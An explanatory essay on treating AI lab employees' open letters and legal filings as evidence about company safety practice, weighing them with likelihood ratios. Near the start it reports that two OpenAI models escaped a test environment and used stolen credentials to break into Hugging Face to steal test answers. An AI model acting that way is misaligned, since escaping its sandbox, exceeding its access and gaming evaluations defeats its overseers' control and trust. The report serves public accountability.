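# Open letters and court filings by AI lab employees as evidence about safety practice

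## The letters and filings, and how to treat them as evidence

Since November 2023, groups of current and former employees of the leading AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Google (including Google DeepMind), Anthropic and Meta, have repeatedly written publicly about their companies' behavior and the risks of their products. Most published open letters, but one group of former OpenAI staff filed a brief in a federal lawsuit to which they were not parties, asking the judge to consider their views.

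Politicians have used these texts as evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an AI safety bill, opens with a long quotation from one of the letters, then two weeks old. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) backs another letter and mentions that more than 1,300 employees had signed it. Both uses assume that people inside the companies know something outsiders don't, and that a collective letter is a fair way to learn it.

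The first assumption is fairly safe, but the second depends on what one wants to learn. Most outsiders want to learn about internal safety practice, meaning what a company actually does about risk: the people, computing power and time it gives to safety work, the tests it runs, whether it follows its own rules, and whether its staff can object.

### Why outsiders depend on staff

Outsiders can see little of this because, as *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, the companies hold a good deal of non-public information about their systems and safeguards, and have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The California analysis quoted this letter, which was published in June 2024. Since then, California has passed SB 53, which became law in September 2025. According to its sponsor's office on the California State Senate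 site, the bill requires large companies to disclose their safety protocols and risk evaluations, redacted to protect intellectual property. The companies make the redactions themselves, so the public still doesn't see their full rules and test results. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Several outside experts thought the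 episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to halt development until its controls improve. At the time of Nolan's report, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, so people outside the company could only guess whether the rule applied and whether OpenAI was following it.

Outside evaluators narrow the gap somewhat. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But outside evaluators work with the access the company grants, while employees are there every day, including on days when nothing happens that the company would have to disclose.

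### Eight documents, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Document | Signers | Share anonymous | Addressee | Request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | OpenAI staff letter to the board | 747 of 770 employees | No figure reported | OpenAI's board of directors | That the directors resign and reinstate Sam Altman and Greg Brockman |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | 13 current and former employees (11 from OpenAI, 2 from Google DeepMind) | 6 of 13 (46%) | Advanced AI companies | Four commitments to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation |
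| 9 September 2024 | Staff letter on California's SB 1047 | About 120 current and former employees of several companies | No figure reported | Governor Gavin Newsom | That the bill become law |
| 11 April 2025 | Former employees' brief in *Musk v. OpenAI* | 12 former OpenAI employees | None | Federal district court in California | Leave to be heard in support of keeping OpenAI under its nonprofit |
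| 23 April 2025 | Not For Private Gain | 37 people and organisations, 10 of them former OpenAI employees | None | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | That they stop OpenAI's restructuring |
| February 2026 | We Will Not Be Divided | Over 450 at first, nearly 900 by 10 March, from Google and OpenAI | About half of the first 450 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | That they refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight |
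| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August, from several companies | 267 of 1,134 (24%) | US government | Support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development |
| October 2026 | Letter by three dismissed OpenAI researchers | 3 | None | Three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI | Keep outside auditors, keep models monitorable, protect open discussion |

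The counts for the larger letters depend on the day they were taken. For We Will Not Be Divided, the early figure comes from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* and the later one from Fortune (2026). For Pacing the Frontier, the anonymous share comes from a copy of the public list that akrolsmir saved on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and the later total comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The 2023 figure is less certain than it looks, because The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) attributed it to people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the demands.

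The documents grouped under the label "AI safety letter" cover quite different subjects. The 2023 letter is about who should run OpenAI. The two documents of April 2025 are about who should own and control it, because OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, planned to move control to a for-profit company. Twelve former employees argued that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025; names listed in Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). We Will Not Be Divided concerns a military customer, and Pacing the Frontier concerns what governments should prepare for. Only Right to Warn and the letter of October 2026 are mainly about the treatment of staff who raise concerns, which is one part of internal safety practice.

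Some of the same people signed several of the eight letters and filings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, signed four, and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, signed at least three.

### What the SB 1047 letter contains

A document can convey little about internal practice even when its signers know a great deal, as the staff letter on SB 1047 shows. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for severe harms and guard against them. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models and protected employees who spoke up about risks. Both houses of the California legislature had passed it, and Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto it. Former OpenAI employees had already written to him and to the leaders of both houses in late August, in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

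The larger statement followed on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI also signed. Tech.co cited a San Francisco Standard breakdown in which 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill. One of those companies was OpenAI, which argued that the bill would slow innovation. The US Chamber of Commerce, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor also opposed it.

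Governor Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and wrote that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. His decision was about a law, so it has no bearing on whether the signers were right about the risks.

The signers made their argument in two sentences. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", and gave biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples. They also called it "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. They did not say in either sentence whether any company was running such tests in September 2024, or how well.

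### Four kinds of statement

A letter like this can contain four kinds of statement. A first-hand fact is something the writer saw, did or heard directly. An inference is a conclusion the writer draws from such facts about something they did not witness. A forecast is about the future, and a demand is about what somebody ought to do. The SB 1047 letter consists of a forecast, a judgement about what companies could and should do, and a demand. The judgement that testing is "feasible" comes nearest to evidence, since people who build such tests are in a position to know whether they can work. But it is an inference about what is possible, and a company can fail to do what is possible.

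Facts and inferences are easiest to tell apart when two sides dispute the same event. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, which is a first-hand fact. Mikita Balesni wrote in a post quoted by Chan that he believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests, which is an inference about other people's motives. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information. An outsider can accept the account of Korbak's role without deciding why OpenAI fired the three.

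Some statements that look like first-hand evidence are repeated from press reports. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) lists six complaints about OpenAI's record, including that the company rushed safety testing to meet a product release schedule and went back on a promise to give 20% of its computing resources to the team responsible for the safety of future systems. Both complaints are about internal safety practice, and ten of the signers had worked at OpenAI. But the letter cites press reports for these claims, and two of the ten had left the company by 2020. Such a claim is only as strong as the original report, so counting both the report and the letter counts the same evidence twice.

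Only first-hand facts and inferences from them bear directly on internal safety practice. Even a researcher at the most careful company could expect AI to make biological weapons easier to build and want a law about it. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed Pacing the Frontier, presumably not to complain about testing at their own companies.

A demand can still rest on an unstated factual claim. When Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, they implied that the existing rules were unclear. Outsiders can check that claim like any other, and it is the part of the demand they should care about.

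### How far a letter should move a reader

Suppose a letter does contain facts or inferences about a company's practice. To judge how much more to believe that the practice is poor, a reader needs to compare how likely the letter would be if the practice were poor with how likely the same letter would be if the practice were sound. The first estimate isn't enough on its own, even if it is very high.

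The likelihood ratio puts the two together. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance in favour for every three against, or a probability of 25%. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

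Suppose a reader wants to judge whether a company regularly skips safety tests that its own rules require. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any letter appears, the reader puts the odds that the company does this at 1 to 3. The reader also thinks the probability that staff would publish a critical letter in any given year is 60% if the company regularly skips required tests and 20% if it doesn't. If a letter then appears, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 3, so the probability that the company regularly skips required tests is now 50%.

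Suppose that of 400 companies like this one, 100 have poor practice and 300 have sound practice. Staff write a letter at 60 of the companies with poor practice (60%) and at 60 of those with sound practice (20%). Each of those 120 letters therefore has an even chance of coming from a company with poor practice.

Suppose instead that staff in this industry write letters readily because many of them worry about AI in general. A critical letter then appears with a probability of 90% if practice is poor and 75% if it is sound, a ratio of only 1.2. The odds of poor practice go from 1 to 3 up to 1.2 to 3, and the probability rises from 25% to about 29%. The letter may be just as alarming to read as the previous one, but it changes the estimate little because it would probably have appeared even if practice were sound.

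A letter can be informative even if it was unlikely to be written. For example, the signers might give the date of a skipped test and identify the internal document that records the decision. Few groups would publish that even at a badly run company, so suppose the probability is 6% if practice is poor and 0.5% if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 12, so prior odds of 1 to 3 that practice is poor become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

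The same rule applies when no letter appears. With the first set of numbers, a year without a letter has a probability of 40% if practice is poor and 80% if it is sound. The ratio is one half, so the probability of poor practice falls from 25% to about 14%. But where employees have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, letters are rarer whether practice is poor or sound, so a year without one is weaker evidence of sound practice.

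The SB 1047 letter looks to me-too signers and leaders alike much like the case of 90% and 75%.

Anyone who expected severe risks from future models had reason to sign the letter, however well or badly their own employer ran its tests. The letter could even be slight evidence of good testing, since people who call testing feasible may have seen it done properly at work. A likelihood ratio close to 1 therefore seems right for the claim that the companies tested poorly in 2024. The same letter is close to proof that some staff disagreed with their employers' position on the bill, because 37 of the signers worked for companies on the other side. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be estimated separately for each claim a letter is used to support.

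Nobody can look up the real values of these probabilities, because there are only a handful of such companies and outsiders rarely find out for certain which of them had poor practice in a given year. But a reader can ask, for each feature of a document, whether it would be less likely to appear in a letter from employees of a well-run company than in one from employees of a poorly run company.

Readers weighing a letter or filing as evidence can ask how specific it is, including whether it names an event, date, person, document or number that someone else could check. They can also ask how many people signed, out of how many who could have, and whether the signers formed their views independently of one another. It may matter who had the chance to sign and who took it, whether the signers gave their names, and whether anyone confirmed the employment of those who did not. A statement made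 to a court under penalty of perjury may deserve different weight from one posted on a website. The signers may have lost something by signing, or stood to gain from it. In some cases, their claims can be compared directly with later disclosures from sources independent of them.

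## What the Right to Warn letter says and leaves out

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has five paragraphs of argument followed by four demands. Its 13 signers published it on 4 June 2024, the month after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had together led the "superalignment" team on controlling future AI systems. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without signing as employees.

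### The letter, sorted by kind of statement

| Paragraph | Assertion | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The signers work or used to work at frontier AI companies | First-hand fact |
| 1 | AI could bring benefits without precedent | Forecast |
| 2 | The risks run from deeper inequality to human extinction | Forecast |
| 2 | Companies, governments and experts have acknowledged these risks | Repeated from public sources |
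| 3 | Scientists, policymakers and the public can help reduce the risks enough | Forecast |
| 3 | Companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and their own governance structures will not change that | Inference |
| 4 | Companies hold non-public information about their systems, safeguards and risk levels | First-hand fact, in general terms |
| 4 | Companies have only weak duties to share it | Repeated from public sources |
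| 4 | Some companies will not share it voluntarily | Forecast |
| 5 | Confidentiality agreements stop the signers from voicing concerns outside their companies | First-hand fact |
| 5 | Whistleblower laws are too narrow, because many of the risks are not yet regulated | Inference |
| 5 | Some signers fear retaliation | First-hand fact |
| 5 | The industry has a history of retaliation | Unsourced |
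| 6 | Companies should adopt four principles | Demand |

Someone who had never worked at an AI company could have written most of the paragraph on risks in *A Right to Warn*. Its nine references, preserved in a copy saved the day after publication, are all to public statements. Three come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three from governments, and three from researchers and campaigners. The signers cited them to show that others share their view of the risks, and did not draw on anything they had learned at work.

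The signers' inside knowledge matters most in the letter's fifth paragraph. They wrote that wide-ranging confidentiality agreements keep them from "voicing our concerns" to anyone outside their companies, which "may be failing" to deal with the problems, and that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". These claims concern the freedom of staff to object. The paragraph's only comment on the rest of internal safety practice is the phrase "may be failing", which is also consistent with a company that was not failing at all.

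The signers accuse no company by name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear only as employers in the list of signatures and as the sources of quotations in the references. The letter describes no specific incident, test, team or budget. Some of the coverage made stronger claims than the letter. *Time* headlined its report "Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers" (Burga, 2024), which turned a general statement about non-public information into an accusation of concealment against two companies.

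### The four principles and OpenAI's reply

The signers asked companies to commit to the following:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding money or shares an employee has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
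3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other channels have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should use it first. Until then they should remain free to go to the public.

The fourth principle drew the most criticism. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, includes an exchange in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it "obviously crazy" to give safety staff what he saw as carte blanche to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.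 Zvi thought Achiam exaggerated but agreed that the fourth principle went too far.

Achiam also disputed a factual claim in the letter, writing that staff who worry about AI had always been free to say so in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. This contradicts the letter only if "voicing our concerns" is read broadly. An OpenAI researcher in 2024 could probably say in public that AI might kill everyone, but could not say that the company had cut short a particular test. Only the second kind of statement would help an outsider judge OpenAI's safety practice.

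OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff, as Roose (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Google declined to comment. The hotline is the only checkable fact in OpenAI's reply, and it meets only part of the letter's second principle, which asks for a channel that reaches regulators and independent experts. The signers had not alleged any incident for Held to deny.

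### What was already known about OpenAI's exit agreements

The claim about contracts is the easiest one in the letter to check, and a journalist had checked much of it before the letter appeared. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

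*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Two people who would soon sign the letter had spoken up by then. Fortune (2024) reported in late May that Daniel Kokotajlo had given up his equity to avoid the agreement, and quoted a thread Jacob Hilton had posted about his own agreement.

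OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork and release former staff from it. But William Saunders, another signer, quoted emails in which OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. OpenAI did release Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the ban on criticism, but he noticed that he still couldn't mention that the ban had existed, so he wrote back to ask for permission. Piper was still confident that OpenAI had released most people, because she had talked to about half a dozen former employees beforehand and all of them later told her they had been released.

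By 4 June, documents and an admission from the chief executive had already established that OpenAI had used its contracts to discourage criticism, so the letter's thirteen signatures could add very little evidence of this.

The letter did go beyond the May reporting in what it said about confidentiality, which is separate from disparagement. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, explained in a comment quoted by Zvi that a promise of confidentiality already covers anything an employee observed inside the company, so a ban on disparagement matters only for criticism based on public information. After OpenAI's concession in May, former staff could therefore give opinions but still could not disclose confidential facts. Hilton added that under OpenAI's sign-on agreements, staff could once lose their vested equity if they were fired for cause, which included breaking confidentiality.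 He wrote that OpenAI had withdrawn that clause too, but that employees might still fear being fired and sued.

All of this evidence concerns OpenAI. There was much less evidence for the signers' claim about "the industry". Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic and was the only current Google DeepMind employee to sign, wrote that he had no specific criticism of how either company treated whistleblowers.

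### Why the specifics might be missing

Critics noticed the gap at once. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that people who sign such letters don't tie their worries to their companies' products and decisions. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control but found a complaint about "a piece of paper they signed". He thought the signers should simply speak and accept the consequences.

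There are three plausible explanations for the letter's lack of detail. Confidentiality agreements may have barred the signers from giving details. The signers may have had none to give. Or some may have had details, but the group left out anything that any of the 13 would not sign.

How much the lack of specifics should count against the signers depends on which explanation is right, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that staff who write a critical letter know of a specific, damaging example 80% of the time if their company's practice is poor, and 30% of the time if it is sound, since careful companies also make mistakes. If nothing stops them from publishing what they know, the letter lacks specifics in 20% of the poor cases and 70% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 20/70, or about 0.29, which counts heavily in the company's favour. If contracts or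 group drafting keep out 90% of the examples, the letter lacks specifics in 92% of the poor cases and 97% of the sound ones. The ratio is then about 0.95, so the missing specifics are almost no evidence either way. If half the examples are kept out, the ratio is about 0.7.

For a reader who began at 25% and for whom the appearance of any critical letter has a ratio of 3, the differences are large:

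| What stood between the signers' knowledge and the text | Ratio for the silence | Probability of poor practice after the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: they had no examples | 0.29 | 22% |
| A filter that stops half of all examples | 0.71 | 41% |
| A filter that stops nine in ten | 0.95 | 49% |

In the top row the reader ends up slightly less worried than before the letter came out.

**A legal bar.** If contracts kept the signers from giving details, we would expect them to give details where they had better protection or were willing to take the risk, and to say openly that they were holding back. They did say they were holding back, though people with nothing to hold back could say so too. The signers had reason to fear the consequences of giving details. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026, for NPR) reports that OpenAI gave the mishandling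 of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing Korbak and his two colleagues. Barnes thought informal pressure mattered as well, because a company can lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Well-run companies also have such contracts and pressure, so if these explain the silence, it is about as likely at a well-run company as at a badly run one, which is a ratio close to 1.

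If the signers had nothing to report, they should have had little to add later, even in protected settings, and some of them might admit it. Nanda did, writing that he had signed "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about" and that he wanted to make clear the letter was not only about OpenAI. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* similarly attributed the recent departures of OpenAI safety staff to unease that the company might overlook future dangers, not to a secret unsafe breakthrough. People in that position have a sincere concern but no incident to report. If that describes most of the signers, the ratio for the silence is nearer 0.3.

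The letter may lack details because 13 people had to agree on it. If so, its signers should be more specific when they write alone, and smaller groups should be more specific than larger ones. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, wrote in Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* that people who join forces disagree about what they are comfortable signing, so the language becomes vague. She did not find this letter especially vague. But an accusation against OpenAI would have required Nanda and Ramana Kumar, the two signers from Google DeepMind, to vouch for events at a company where the signature list does not show that either had worked. It would also have defeated Nanda's reason for signing. In October 2026, Korbak and colleagues needed agreement among only three people, and could write about their own dismissals and their own part in a named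 investigation. Group drafting removes details at good and bad companies alike. It is a weaker excuse than a legal bar, though, because an example that all 11 OpenAI signers knew and thought serious might well have survived. A ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 seems reasonable.

The explanations make different predictions about what signers would say on their own, and two of them soon said a good deal.

### Kokotajlo and the test in India

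Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, gave the *New York Times* an example for its report on the letter. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022, he said, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Somebody had told him that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

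Kokotajlo's account is far more specific than anything in the letter, with details of the country, year, product, model and rule involved. It is also second-hand, and Kokotajlo did not claim to have witnessed the test or the failure to get approval.

In the first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the charge, saying that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Platformer, writing while that denial stood, treated the story as the only concrete charge, though a disputed one.

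A later version of Roose's article carries a second statement from Shaw that reverses the denial. Shaw said that Microsoft had found, after more research, that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of the model that became GPT-4 (a flight is a limited trial on real users). He also said that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Shaw thus confirmed the two points that were easiest to check, the model used and the lack of prior approval. He did not address whether the board had failed to act when it found out about the tests.

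Traces of the test had been public for more than a year. Fortune (2023) found a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, saying a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", and did not mention GPT-4. In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft dates the joint board's procedures to 2021, before the GPT-4 test, and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them. An outsider with all three sources could have suspected that something was wrong, but would have needed an insider to learn that the Indian chatbot used GPT-4 and that nobody had approved it beforehand.

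More support came in April 2026 from a *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They reported that an employee took Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in the hours of briefing she had just attended. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told them, "It just was kind of completely ignored." Hilton also signed the letter, so his account is not independent of the group, but Microsoft's account is independent and went against the company's interests.

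Kokotajlo gave another checkable figure in August 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI systems at OpenAI were left. Goldman listed eight of those who had gone, besides Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on risk, but he gave no example of a blocked paper. He had left in April, so he must have learned of some of the departures from others, and he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. OpenAI's reply repeated its June statement about the letter almost word for word and did not dispute the figures.

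### Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on its technical staff. That September he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He attached the letter, which he had signed with 12 others, as an appendix, so readers can compare the group's statement with his own.

The strongest passage in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) concerns security. Saunders wrote that during his time at OpenAI, the company had "long periods of time where there were vulnerabilities" that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check this first-hand account because he gave no dates and did not describe the flaw. But OpenAI could have, and hundreds of engineers were in a position to contradict him.

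Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on superalignment at OpenAI and did not sign the letter, gives it some support. He said in a podcast interview in June 2024 that he had written a memo about the company's weak security and shown it to the board after a serious incident. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information. By his account, which Zvi summarises, the company told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. If that is true, his firing is an example of the retaliation the signers said they feared. Zvi had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week later, but this is one side of a dispute.

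Saunders's other statements about practice are less specific. He credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but wrote that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", without naming an occasion. Fortune (2024) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. Saunders had left three months before the launch, so the report cannot confirm anything he saw, although it fits the pattern he described.

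He also said that the leaders of the superalignment team and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told Farrow and Marantz of the *New Yorker* that it had received 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, not the promised 20%.

### Whether the details count for the letter

Kokotajlo and Saunders both had something to report in June 2024, so the letter's silence cannot mean that none of the signers did. A legal bar or group drafting could explain it, and group drafting fits a little better. Kokotajlo told the *Times* about an internal failure at the time of the letter, so the confidentiality agreements it criticised evidently did not stop everybody. They may still have stopped others, especially those who had not left OpenAI. The letter's silence should therefore count only slightly in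 the companies' favour, with a ratio nearer 0.9 than 0.3.

The two men's statements do not necessarily give the letter the same weight. By signing it, the other 11 did not assert that Microsoft had skipped a review or that engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Hilton later backed the account of the India test, but outsiders do not know how many of the remaining ten had heard of either problem. Microsoft's confirmation is a good reason to believe Kokotajlo the next time he reports something from inside OpenAI. It is much less reason to believe a signer the reader knows nothing about, and it is no reason to think worse of Google DeepMind.

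The India episode directly supports one part of the letter, the claim that companies hold information about their safeguards that the public cannot count on them to share. Microsoft's public account was incomplete in 2023 and wrong in 2024, and the company corrected it only after Kokotajlo, a former employee of its partner OpenAI, had spoken to a newspaper. The correction was possible because Kokotajlo had made a specific claim that Microsoft had to confirm or deny, so its denial could be proved wrong. OpenAI did not face that risk when it answered the letter, because the letter described no incident.

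The Right to Warn letter is weak evidence about how well the companies tested their models, because employees would be only slightly more likely to write it if testing were poor than if it were good. Nanda's explanation is the best evidence for this, since he signed with no complaint about his own employer. The letter is somewhat stronger evidence about OpenAI, where 11 of the 13 signatories had worked and several had resigned over what they saw.

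Platformer predicted that the letter would be "a Rorschach test for whoever reads it", confirming the fears of people already worried about AI and the impatience of those who were not. People should respond in roughly this way to evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1.

Fast Company placed the letter in a long line of open letters about AI and asked whether they were bringing diminishing returns. Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas at Austin, said that when so many appear, a lot of them get lost because people have limited attention. His point is about influence, and a letter that nobody reads can still be good evidence. But repetition also makes a letter less valuable as evidence when the same people make the same general argument again without adding a new fact.

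Mitchell admitted that she, too, was tired of such letters. She had declined to sign several that she agreed with and considered relevant, because they had begun to blur together. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that someone disagreed with a letter.

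## What the number of signatures shows

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on its first day, 87 times as many as *A Right to Warn*. Congressman Gottheimer cited the total when he backed the statement, and some news outlets put it in their headlines, such as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. How persuasive the total should be depends on what the signers agreed to and how independently they decided to sign.

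### The statement of July 2026

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement went online on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than anyone can understand or control it. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

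Nearly all of the statement consists of forecasts and demands. The exception is the remark about automating research, which insiders are well placed to make. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, added a comment saying that the models do more of his team's work every month. That is first-hand evidence about how fast AI is developing, but the statement doesn't mention any company's tests, safety staff or internal rules.

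Many of the signers run these companies or their research. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of the company's other founders, among them Olah and Jared Kaplan. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, who leads its research, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, which suggests that their staff risked little by signing. OpenAI said in its endorsement, which Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so. Anthropic pointed to its recent research on AI that improves itself.

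OpenAI may also have influenced the petition's text. The day after the launch, Sam Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported the remark as being about OpenAI researchers. Researchers acting for themselves could have pushed to include a complaint about OpenAI, but its management would be unlikely to help write one. If management did take part, the lack of criticism of OpenAI in the text is not evidence that the signers had none.

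Some of the coverage paired the number of signatures with a stronger demand than the signers had made. CNN's story, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described top staff as urging the government to slow AI down. The signers had asked for the means to do that later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

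### What share of staff signed

The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on launch day has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The remaining 18 worked at smaller AI companies such as Thinking Machines, or at other large ones such as Microsoft and Amazon.

The best available estimates of each company's headcount are those Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same day, which Zvi quotes. Trask calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. His counts of signers are slightly higher than akrolsmir's, perhaps partly because he searched the web page for each company's name, which can also appear in job titles and comments.

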